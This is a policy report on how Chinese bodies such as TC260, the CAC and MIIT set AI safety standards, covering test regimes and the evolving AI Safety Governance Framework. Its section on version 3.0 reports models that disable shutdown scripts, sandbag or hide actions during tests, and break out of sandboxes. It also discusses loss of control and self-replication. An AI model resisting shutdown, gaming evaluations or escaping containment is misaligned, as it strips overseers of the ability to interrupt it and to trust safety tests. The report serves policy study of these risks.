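TC260 has two levels of membership. The committee itself had 112 members in September 2025, according to the *Report on TC260 Second Standards Week* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. Five members represented foreign-funded companies such as Intel, IBM and Siemens. More than 800 organisations, about 50 of them foreign, belonged to the working groups that draft the standards. The committee's members vote on finished drafts, so most of the 800 can influence a standard's wording but not its final approval.

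A national standard normally goes through these steps:

1. Organisations propose a project, often on a subject that TC260 has said it wants to cover.
2. The Standardization Administration of China approves the project.
3. A working group writes a draft and discusses it at meetings held twice a year.
4. TC260 publishes the draft for 60 days of public comment.
5. The committee reviews the revised text and votes.
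6. The Standardization Administration approves the standard, numbers it and issues it.

The working procedures of the national data standards committee, a body similar to TC260, require at least three member organisations to apply together to propose a standard. The applicants must name a lead organisation and submit a fairly complete draft in one of two application rounds a year. If TC260 works in a similar way, a researcher with an idea for a test would need at least three member organisations to back it.

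The public has 60 days to comment on a voluntary standard, twice the 30 days that the CAC usually allows for a binding rule. TC260 can also publish technical documents and practice guides under its own name, which is much quicker than waiting for a national standard.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

TC260 began planning standards for generative AI before the CAC had finished its rule. Sun and Zeng report that it published two lists of 48 planned standards between May and July 2023, three of them on generative AI. On 11 October, less than two months after the Interim Measures took effect, it released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The final version, TC260-003, followed on 29 February 2024.

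TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) gets its force from the security assessment and algorithm filing that Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires. Under the standard, a company should assess itself against the standard's tests when it files and submit a report. Regulators may then use the standard to judge how safe the service is.

There is good evidence that companies follow TC260-003. Kwan Yee Ng said in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, that the self-assessments companies needed for registration largely followed it. Ng works at Concordia AI, which follows these filings closely. The filings that Pi and colleagues described also include annotation rules, lists of blocked keywords and test questions, all of which TC260-003 calls for.

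TC260-003 leaves regulators a lot of discretion. A company that fails a requirement can explain why, and can use a different safeguard if it proves the effect is the same. A company that fails some requirements reports that it has "partially" met them, but TC260-003 does not say whether it may launch. Nor does it guarantee approval to a company that passes everything. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for security and legal affairs must sign the report, which gives them a personal reason to take it seriously.

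In April 2025 the government turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) states in its introduction that it supports filing, testing and evaluation. The standard is only recommended, and companies that use generative AI only internally can ignore it because the Interim Measures do not apply to them. A public chatbot provider that ignored it would have to persuade the regulator to accept some other proof of safety.

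TC260-003 gave regulators a detailed test 20 months before the national standard took effect. By the end of 2025, developers had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the CAC, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). Many of these models must have been registered when the only finished test was TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 had issued itself.

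### The 31 risks

The national standard lists 31 risks in five categories. A company should write at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two categories and at least 20 for each of the others, which gives the following minimums:

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 |
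| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |
| **Total** | **31** | | **1,130** |

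The whole bank should contain at least 2,000 questions, so a company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. Its list of sensitive keywords should have at least 10,000 entries. The company should update the keywords every week and the questions every month.

These numbers differ in legal weight. The main text of the standard requires that at least 90% of a model's outputs be free of the 31 risks. It also bars companies from using a data source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers the first four categories. Most of the other numbers are in an appendix marked "for reference". In TC260-003 they were in the main text, though often as recommendations. Moving them to the appendix may make little difference in practice, since regulators decide what to check.

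### One chatbot's assessment

Suppose a company is building a text chatbot and first samples each source of training data. In a sample of 1,000 pages from one web forum, 60 contain prohibited material, so the company must drop the forum. It can use another forum with 40 such pages out of 1,000, but must filter out the prohibited material before training.

The company then writes its 2,000 general questions and two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the chatbot should refuse, such as requests for help with inciting separatism. The second contains questions it should answer on subjects including China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health, so a company can't pass the test by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

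The assessment might go as follows. The samples and pass marks come from the standard, and the results are invented.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 documents | 96% clean | 3,880 clean (97%) | Yes |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data, here 5 million documents | 98% clean | 4.93 million clean (98.6%) | Yes |
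| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 930 acceptable (93%) | Yes |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 945 acceptable (94.5%) | Yes |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 291 refused (97%) | Yes |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 24 refused (8%) | No |

The chatbot is too cautious, so the company retrains it to refuse less. It now refuses only 12 of the 300 harmless questions (4%), but it also refuses only 282 of the 300 dangerous ones (94%), which is too few to pass the other refusal test. The company has to keep adjusting the model until it can distinguish the two kinds of question, which is harder than making it refuse more or less often overall.

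The tests for harmful answers are easier to pass than they look because the 90% threshold applies to all 31 risks combined. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions concern separatism and the chatbot gives a prohibited answer to every one. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, so a chatbot with no other faults would score about 97.5%. A regulator would probably notice such a failure on a politically sensitive subject, but not from the score alone.

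Companies also write their own question banks, because the standard does not supply a common one. A company could choose questions it knows its model handles well. The local CAC offices that test large models before accepting a filing may catch this. Even so, two companies' scores are not comparable unless both models answered the same questions.

An average score suits offensive content better than it suits the most severe dangers. A company can reduce mild stereotypes over time if they appear in one answer in ten, but a model that gives a working method for making a chemical weapon that often has failed completely. Researchers who want the standard to cover such dangers would need a different kind of pass mark as well as new questions.

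### A clause on deception and weapons

For a few months in 2024, the text covered the long-term risks of generative AI. TC260-003 tells companies to pay close attention to these risks, to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The October 2023 draft contained none of this, so TC260 added it during the revision.

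The clause is in Chapter 4, but the assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8. A company could therefore report that it had fully met the requirements without checking for any of these dangers.

By 17 May 2024, 78 days later, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), the first public draft of the national standard, had replaced the clause with a general overview. The final version also does not mention models that deceive people, models that replicate themselves, or weapons. A careful company could still write a question about nerve agents under "promotion of terrorism" or harm to health, but the standard contains no instruction to do so.

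Neither version explains the deletion. The drafters may have thought that a duty with no test did not belong in a national standard, but they kept other vague duties, such as "fully" demonstrating that it is necessary and safe to use generative AI in a given field. They may also have decided that the subject fit better in guidance, since TC260 covered it in the Safety Framework that September. Companies may also have objected, though they had little reason to, since the clause placed no burden on them.

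Companies had more reason to care about other parts of the text, several of which became less demanding:

| Requirement | October 2023 draft | TC260-003, February 2024 | May 2024 draft | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay attention to long-term risks | No | Yes | No | No |
| Errors in the model's answers | Forbidden | Reduce them | Reduce them | Reduce them |
| Use only third-party foundation models that are on file with regulators | Yes | Yes | No | No |
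| Assess the supply chain for chips and software | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspect the model regularly for backdoors | No | No | No | Yes |

TC260 reopened an argument about errors that companies had already won. Three months after the CAC dropped its demand for accurate output from the Interim Measures, TC260's draft standard required that answers contain no erroneous content. The committee then softened this requirement in the same way. A concession in a binding rule is therefore not secure until it is also in the standard.

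Not every change helped companies. Looking for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, takes substantial technical work. The final standard also has more detailed procedures for checking personal data and copyright. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, question how enforceable its stricter measures are, given that Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

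### Guidelines for emergencies

The generative AI standard deals mainly with preventing harm before launch. In September 2025 TC260 published practice guidelines on what a company should do when something goes wrong. AI Safety in China describes three types of incident:

- **Content:** the service produces illegal or harmful material, including instruction in hacking or data theft.
- **Data:** somebody leaks, alters or poisons data.
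- **Cyberattack:** an attacker tampers with the model or makes the service unavailable.

Companies grade incidents by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The most serious of the four levels includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the second most serious includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Companies should prepare response teams, run drills and monitor their models' inputs and outputs. In an emergency they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model, and they should report significant incidents to regulators.

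The guidelines mention AI-assisted cyberattacks only briefly and do not cover other dangerous misuse or loss of control. But the response teams and reporting channels could be useful in a more severe emergency. A regulator that learns of a data leak within hours has at least a contact at the company and a procedure to follow if a model behaves dangerously. Adding a new type of incident to an existing guide should also be easier than building a system after a disaster.

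### A working group for AI safety

Until 2026 TC260 handled AI mainly in a special group for emerging technologies, which also dealt with quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 it announced Working Group 9 (WG9), which works only on AI safety and security. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* records that on the same day TC260 invited organisations to join. TC260 asked the group to study existing standards and propose a system of new ones. AI was also the main subject of the committee's meetings that spring, taking up four of the eight plenary speeches, according to SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026).

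WG9's chair, Zhou Bowen, directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which runs its own evaluations of frontier risks. The four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. AI Safety in China reports that at the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore whether countries could recognise each other's test results.

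The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more conventional:

- grading the security of AI applications;
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
- services that imitate human personality;
- AI agents;
- safety guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

Work on agents and guardrails could cover deception or loss of control, but none of the six is specifically about either. The group's update to TC260's January 2025 list of intended AI safety standards will be a better indication of its plans. TC260 based that list on the first version of the Safety Framework and had not revised the list by the time WG9 began work.

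Concordia AI announced in spring 2026 that WG9 had admitted it as a member. Organisations that work specifically on AI safety rarely have a formal place in Chinese standard-setting. Membership lets Concordia AI comment on drafts within the group and look for partners for a proposal. But TC260's working groups have hundreds of member organisations, so admission is not evidence of influence, and Concordia AI has not yet named a clause that it changed.

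### Agents and the grading of applications

TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents soon after creating the group. The report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 security threats with countermeasures for each. According to Concordia AI's summary, the report deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help guard against loss of control.

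The report proposes eight new standards and gives six of them priority for the next one or two years. The first is a basic security framework for agents. Others cover testing, connections between agents, groups of agents that work together, and the grading of agent applications. Committee reports like this one matter to researchers because they come out before the standards are drafted, when it is easier to get something included, such as a test for agents that hide their actions.

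Work on grading AI applications has gone further. SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists the project as still being drafted, and TC260 released a draft for comment on 15 July. The deadline for comments is probably 13 September 2026, exactly 60 days after the release. China Briefing gives the year as 2027, probably by mistake, and remarks on the unusually long period.

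Under the draft, a developer or operator classifies an application by the setting where it is used, by its task, and by its capability and autonomy. The developer or operator then grades the application on five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The strictest applicable grade decides the overall level. An agent that controls equipment in a chemical plant might pose little risk of spreading false information but a major risk to the physical world, so it would presumably count as major overall.

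An appendix lists risks to computer systems, information, the physical world, human thinking and ethics. This list is much broader than the 31 risks in the generative AI standard, most of which concern a model's outputs. Including autonomy is also useful to safety researchers because it gives regulators a reason to treat a capable agent more strictly than a simple chatbot in the same industry.

The draft sorts applications into levels, so its effect will depend on the duties that other rules and standards attach to each level. In July 2026 TC260 was also looking for participants to write security documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting, and these could set some of those duties. Grading also relies on estimates of probability. A company can estimate how often its chatbot invents facts by counting past cases, but it has no past cases to count for a disaster that has never happened,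 and could in good faith give that risk a low grade.

### MIIT's own standards

SESEC's *Recent China's Standardization Development* (2026) explains that Chinese ministries can issue standards for the industries they oversee, and that the Standardization Administration only keeps these on file. MIIT has used this power to build a standards system parallel to TC260's.

MIIT planned its own AI standards committee, with the secretariat at CAICT. The plan gives priority to standards for large models and includes risk identification, safety governance, ethics and data security, all of which overlap with TC260's work. MIIT also dominates TC28, the national committee for general information technology standards. TC28's chairman and three of its vice-chairmen come from the ministry, and two other vice-chairmen come from military and defence-industry bodies, according to SESEC's *Composition Plan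 of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026).

Government and party bodies compete to some extent for control over the planning of AI standards. In January 2024, MIIT's science and technology department alone published the draft *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), a national plan for AI standards, for two weeks of public comment. The final version also bears the name of the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the party body that shares its staff with the CAC. Evidently, either that office wanted a role in the plan or MIIT needed its support.

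In 2026 MIIT gained a binding rule to build standards on when it led the new measures on AI ethics review. Concordia AI reports that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) plan supporting standards that would cover risk assessment, review procedures and the skills reviewers need. If ethics committees use these standards to decide which research projects may proceed, they could gain force much as TC260's did. They would also apply earlier than TC260's, to research that has not yet produced a public service.

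The rivalry has limits because many of the same institutions work on both sides. CESI belongs to MIIT but is listed first among the organisations that drafted TC260-003, and a CAICT expert is a vice-chair of WG9. For now, TC260's standards matter more to a company launching a chatbot, because the CAC controls the filing, while MIIT's matter more to a company that wants a certificate to show its customers.

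### Who holds the pen

Unlike the CAC's rules, Chinese standards name the organisations and people who drafted them. By a count of the two lists, companies made up 17 of the 35 organisations behind TC260-003 and 23 of the 41 behind the national standard:

| Type of organisation | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, including state-owned ones | 17 | 23 |
| Universities | 8 | 8 |
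| State institutes, laboratories and agencies | 10 | 10 |

Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and Ant Group are on both lists, and DeepSeek is only on the second. Neither list includes a foreign company, although dozens belong to TC260's working groups.

Companies outnumber state institutes, but the institutes appear to lead. CESI and CNCERT are the first two names on both lists, where lead drafters usually appear, and all five leaders of WG9 come from state bodies or state-backed laboratories. Companies seem to have the most influence over requirements that are costly or impossible to meet, such as the ban on errors. The drafts do not show who asked for changes to these requirements, but companies had the most to gain from them.

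The lists also provide the best public evidence of what particular academics did. Zhang Linghan, the law professor, is among the main drafters of both documents, so she was on the team that wrote tests regulators use. A Yang Min is also among the main drafters of both, very probably the Fudan University computer scientist whose team builds tests for dangerous behaviour in AI agents. Fudan is also on both lists.

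If that identification is right, a researcher who studies severe AI risks was on the drafting team both when the clause on deception and weapons was added and when it was removed. He may have argued for the clause or had nothing to do with it. Either way, his presence among dozens of named drafters was not enough to keep it in the text.

Zhou Bowen has a stronger position as chair of WG9 because he can influence which standards the group proposes. He still needs state institutes to agree and companies to accept tests that may delay their products. Regulators could add such tests without a new law. Ng pointed out in 2024 that if regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could ask developers to add that risk to the assessment they already submit for registration.

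## How loss-of-control risk entered official guidance

In May 2024 TC260 dropped weapons and self-replicating AI from its draft standard for chatbots. Both subjects returned that September in the non-binding Safety Framework, which the committee has revised every September since. The first version treats loss of control as a future possibility, while the third cites models that have already resisted shutdown.

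### Version 1.0: a remote possibility

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted its substantial treatment of frontier risks. The official English text, reprinted in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), covers weapons under the misuse of dual-use technology. The drafters feared that AI would greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They also expected attackers to use AI to find and exploit software flaws automatically.

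Loss of control comes last in a list of ethical risks, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. The drafters could not rule out that future AI would acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. They did not explain how a system might get from one step to the next.

The countermeasures for weapons were more specific than those for loss of control. Developers were to keep sensitive data about weapons out of their training sets and get better at tracing what customers used their systems for. The closest safeguard against loss of control was a call for emergency controls on AI in critical sectors, which would be just as useful in an ordinary malfunction.

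Version 1.0 also proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passed a certain threshold. This could cover a powerful model before it was offered to the public, whereas the Interim Measures require filing only for public services that could sway opinion.

### Version 2.0: open weights and emergency stops

The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework followed on 15 September 2025. It kept the overall structure and added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in the new version and highlight its deeper discussion of catastrophic risks.

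The drafters now warned that extremists and terrorists might acquire dangerous knowledge about weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it composes an answer. They kept the earlier remedy of excluding weapons data from training. This doesn't address the new warning well, because a model that never trained on a paper about nerve agents may still be able to find and explain it.

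Sheehan and Singer write that Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The drafters warned that a flaw in a popular base model could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious models. Their countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread. This does not address the risk from criminals, and Sheehan and Singer find it unsatisfying.

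The loss-of-control scenario became more specific. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), it now described how AI might undergo a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The drafters added a governance principle on preventing loss of control. In a new appendix on trustworthy AI, they put human control first and called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, they suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" to halt a system at once.

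An emergency stop is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the operator controls the computers running the model and the model cannot tamper with the switch. The operator doesn't control copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

### Version 3.0: faults in existing models

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, opens with a warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. It says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress in this way, and calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of that progress will exceed human foresight and control. In 2025, the drafters had described such a leap as something that might come later.

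The principle on preventing loss of control now gives AI agents as its main example. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". In the same chapter, the drafters also ask for prompt action against risks to human survival and for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks.

A less conspicuous change may matter more. Version 3.0 still lists escape from human control among the wider consequences of AI for society, but it also puts several of the warning signs among the ordinary safety faults of models, next to hallucination. To complete a task, a model may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed note gives three kinds of case, which the drafters attribute to industry reports:

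- a model that received an order to shut down edited or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task;
- a model that noticed it was in a test deliberately did worse, or concealed what it had done, to get a more favourable result;
- a model trying to raise its test score broke out of its isolated environment and into a real outside system.

The first case undermines one of the remedies in version 2.0, because a one-click stop is little use if the model can change what the click does. The second is a problem for anyone who relies on pre-release tests. The drafters conclude much the same, writing that such behaviour challenges both people's ability to interrupt AI and the validity of safety evaluations.

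Version 3.0 treats open and closed models as unsafe in different ways. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot repair every copy. A closed model's safeguards are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. The comparison suits a country whose developers promote open weights, but the point about repairs is an important admission, because a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after releasing an open model cannot withdraw it.

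Cyberattacks now have their own section. The drafters expect that AI will let unskilled attackers mount complex operations using plain-language instructions, and that traditional rule-based defences will fail. They add that an agent with a legitimate task might decide by itself to attack another system, which in severe cases could cause a large incident without warning. The chapter's list of risks also includes foreign export controls that cut off chips and software, which shows how broad the term *anquan* can be.

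Agents take up more of Version 3.0 than any other new subject. It sorts their risks into identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. An appendix on managing these risks fills nine pages of the Chinese text, three times the length of the appendix on grading. TC260's report on agents from that spring was probably a source, since it breaks down an agent's work in a similar way. The drafters base grading on an application's setting, level of intelligence and scale, and match the countermeasures to the grade.

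They also want regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision, and more testing. Li Yangchun, of a research institute under the CAC, described the testing plan to state television. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out reviews and spot checks, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Tests would change as the technology did. But if models deliberately do worse when they recognise a test, all three checks could accept the same misleading result.

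### Who contributed

A coalition centred on the CAC produced both recent versions. TC260 released version 2.0 with CNCERT, and Sheehan and Singer place both organisations under the CAC. The acknowledgements also list technical organisations close to the government, research laboratories, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei.

The official announcement of version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), credits the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre by name. It refers to the other contributors only as specialist bodies, research institutes and companies, though CNCERT and the big companies may well have taken part again. Staff from the CAC's institutes also explained the document on television.

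Companies had an interest in the passages on open weights. Alibaba, for example, releases many open models, and a strict countermeasure would have hurt its business considerably. Its presence could explain why the countermeasures in version 2.0 were so mild, but the government also supports open models and might have wanted a mild text without any lobbying.

Neither Sheehan and Singer nor the official announcement of version 3.0 names an individual safety researcher among the contributors. According to The Straits Times, the CAC's website carried an expert interpretation of version 2.0, which said the loss-of-control principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including AI "breaking loose". The CAC was evidently willing to publish such language, but that doesn't show the expert helped write the principle.

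### Where the wording came from

Part of version 1.0 most likely came from TC260's earlier work, since the clause it had deleted already covered weapons and self-replication. That clause did not include power-seeking, but this was a familiar concern in foreign safety research, and CAICT had begun testing Chinese models for it in 2024. In March 2024, Chinese and foreign scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing had also proposed red lines on self-replication, power-seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Version 1.0 overlaps considerably with these proposals, but by then the ideas were circulating widely, and a drafter could have found them in many places.

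Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explainer of version 2.0, has acknowledged foreign influence on the document. Hong told China Daily that the text aligned China further with international norms and responded to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI". The remark covers the document's broad vocabulary and does not identify a source for the passage on a leap in intelligence.

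The cases in version 3.0 are much easier to trace because they are specific. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, published experiments in which OpenAI models edited or disabled a script meant to shut them down. The first case almost certainly summarizes those results or news reports about them. The third resembles an incident of July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents carried out an intrusion that the model-hosting platform Hugging Face then investigated. So foreign experiments and incidents reached an official Chinese text, though the drafters could have read about the work without any contact with the researchers.

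Some of the language is political. China's Global AI Governance Initiative said in October 2023 that AI should "always remain under human control", and TC260 wrote version 1.0 of the Safety Framework to implement that initiative. Xi Jinping repeated the phrase in July 2026, and the new version of the principle, issued two months later, ends with nearly the same words. Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", in the translation given by DigiChina's *Forum*. The Safety Framework had used the first category since 2024 and the second since 2025, so Xi's terms may have come from the committee.

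### The CAC's statements in September 2026

The Safety Framework is formally the work of a standards committee, so the regulator's own statements matter. On 10 September 2026, four days before version 3.0 came out, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The biology warning is the more unusual for an agency that mainly oversees online content. It also went further than the government's arms control white paper of late 2025. According to AI Safety in China, that paper raised the danger of AI and dual-use chemicals but no other misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks.

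Officials raised more conventional concerns about practical work. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that compliance testing had gaps. He wanted regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. He also asked for better handling of risks involving both data security and personal information. Guardrail tests could cover requests for help with a biological weapon, but Wang did not mention biology, deception or resistance to shutdown.

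On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American systems could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. A minister can hold that view without believing that any model will escape its operators, so official alarm about powerful AI isn't always about loss of control, even when it appears in the same week as warnings that are.

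### What it obliges anyone to do

The Safety Framework is not itself binding, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty under it. This is true even of the passages that sound like prohibitions. In a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter said that version 3.0 drew red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Regulators could fine a company for crossing those lines only if a binding rule included them.

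The guest, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, compared the Safety Framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Wen argued that companies should therefore check themselves against it first, and that those that follow it will earn users' trust. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) makes the same argument in English. The argument is plausible, since regulators came to rely on TC260-003 in much this way. But TC260-003 has sample sizes and pass marks, while the principle on loss of control gives officials no score to check. Wen gave no example of a regulator who had used the Safety Framework to judge a product.

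The framework is more useful in practice as a plan for later standards. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. TC260 published its list of planned standards in January 2025, only four months after version 1.0. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that industry bodies could also collect case studies and write association standards, which might later become industry or national ones. A researcher with a new test may find it easier to start with an association standard than with a national project.

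### A plan for regulation or a declaration?

Sheehan and Singer think the Safety Framework is mainly for a domestic audience and therefore a fair guide to future rules. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings a week later, where China presented a different AI initiative.

Some evidence also suggests that the framework has a diplomatic purpose. TC260 publishes an official English translation, and in a statement on version 2.0, quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC promised cooperation under multilateral mechanisms and benefits for all of humanity. Version 3.0 appeared shortly before talks with the United States in which AI was to feature prominently, but the timing is weak evidence because the release again fell in cybersecurity week.

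What happened to particular passages afterwards is a better test:

| Subject | Later document | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI content (1.0) | Labelling measures and mandatory standard, 2025 | Binding |
| Weapons and self-replication (1.0) | National standard for generative AI, April 2025 | Not mentioned |
| Human control over final decisions (2.0) | Opinions on AI agents, May 2026 | Included, but not binding |
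| Risk grading (2.0) | Draft standard, July 2026 | Included in the draft |

Risk grading is a better example of guidance becoming standards than the labels Sheehan and Singer cite, since the CAC had required labels on synthetic media before the Safety Framework existed. TC260 invited organisations to help write the risk-grading standard ten days after it released version 2.0 of the framework, and had a draft ready within ten months.

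The agent opinions also support the view that version 2.0 foreshadows policy. They call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, list "operational loss of control" as a risk, and state that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. They closely resemble version 2.0, and the CAC was involved in both.

The generative AI standard is the strongest counterevidence. TC260 finished it seven months after publishing version 1.0 and chose not to restore the deleted clause. The committee was thus unwilling to mention these dangers in a document that companies use to get a chatbot approved, even though it had described them in guidance.

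China's leaders may not have settled their own view of loss-of-control risk. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the government had put AI safety up for discussion, partly because groups inside China had raised it, but hadn't decided its position. DigiChina's forum found it unclear whether the leadership shares safety researchers' worries about AI that pursues the wrong goals. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, came closer to those worries, warning that after an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read the article as the journal's own opinion, and it did not call for slowing AI down.

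On this record, the Safety Framework is a fairly good guide to what TC260 will do about agents and risk grading, where companies already sell products and regulators need a way to sort them. It has been a poor guide to what the committee does about weapons and self-replication. The working group that Zhou Bowen chairs could change that by proposing a standard with a measurable test, such as whether an agent that can edit its own shutdown script leaves the script unchanged.

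## Scientists' access to leaders and China's AI safety association

Most experts who work on China's AI rules deal with a regulator or a committee. A few scientists can also reach the party leaders who set the regulators' priorities, because they lecture to or advise those leaders, or are too eminent to ignore. In February 2025, several of these scientists helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Xi Jinping's language on AI risk has become more specific since then, but there is little proof that the scientists caused the change.

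### Lectures to the Politburo

The Politburo, the party's 24 top officials, holds a "collective study session" about every six weeks. An expert usually lectures, and Xi then gives a speech. On 25 April 2025 the subject was AI, for the first time since 2018, and the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a specialist in computer vision at Xi'an Jiaotong University. The official account, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), says of Zheng only that he lectured and made suggestions. Nearly all the rest summarises Xi's speech.

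Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) describes these remarks as one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then. Xi spent more of the speech on chips, software, data and industrial uses of AI.

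Zheng probably did not change Xi's mind during the session, given how the party prepares these lectures. ChinaTalk reports that party staff choose the expert and work with them until the lecture fits the leader's priorities. A professor who lectured in 2013 said preparation took more than three months, and there can be up to three dress rehearsals. The sessions usually broadcast views the leader already holds. An expert may still teach the staff something during preparation, but outsiders have no record of it.

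Zheng first spoke publicly about frontier risks in July 2025, so his speech is weak evidence of what he told the Politburo in April. He told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that once AI was in charge of its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Version 3.0 of the Safety Framework opens with a very similar warning, but it came out more than a year later, when the idea was common.

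ChinaTalk notes that Gao Wen, who lectured at the 2018 session, co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence. That paper appeared in 2021, so the party cannot have chosen him because of it.

A third session shows how much the official summaries can leave out. In January 2026 Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, lectured on "future industries" such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion and robotics. *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), a translation of the summary by the US think tank CSIS, says only that China should "guard against related risks". Months later the party journal *Qiushi* printed Xi's whole speech, published in English as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). In the full Chinese text, Xi again asks for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the first danger he lists is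 technology getting out of control (技术失控). The April 2025 summary does not mention loss of control either, but someone may have raised it at that session.

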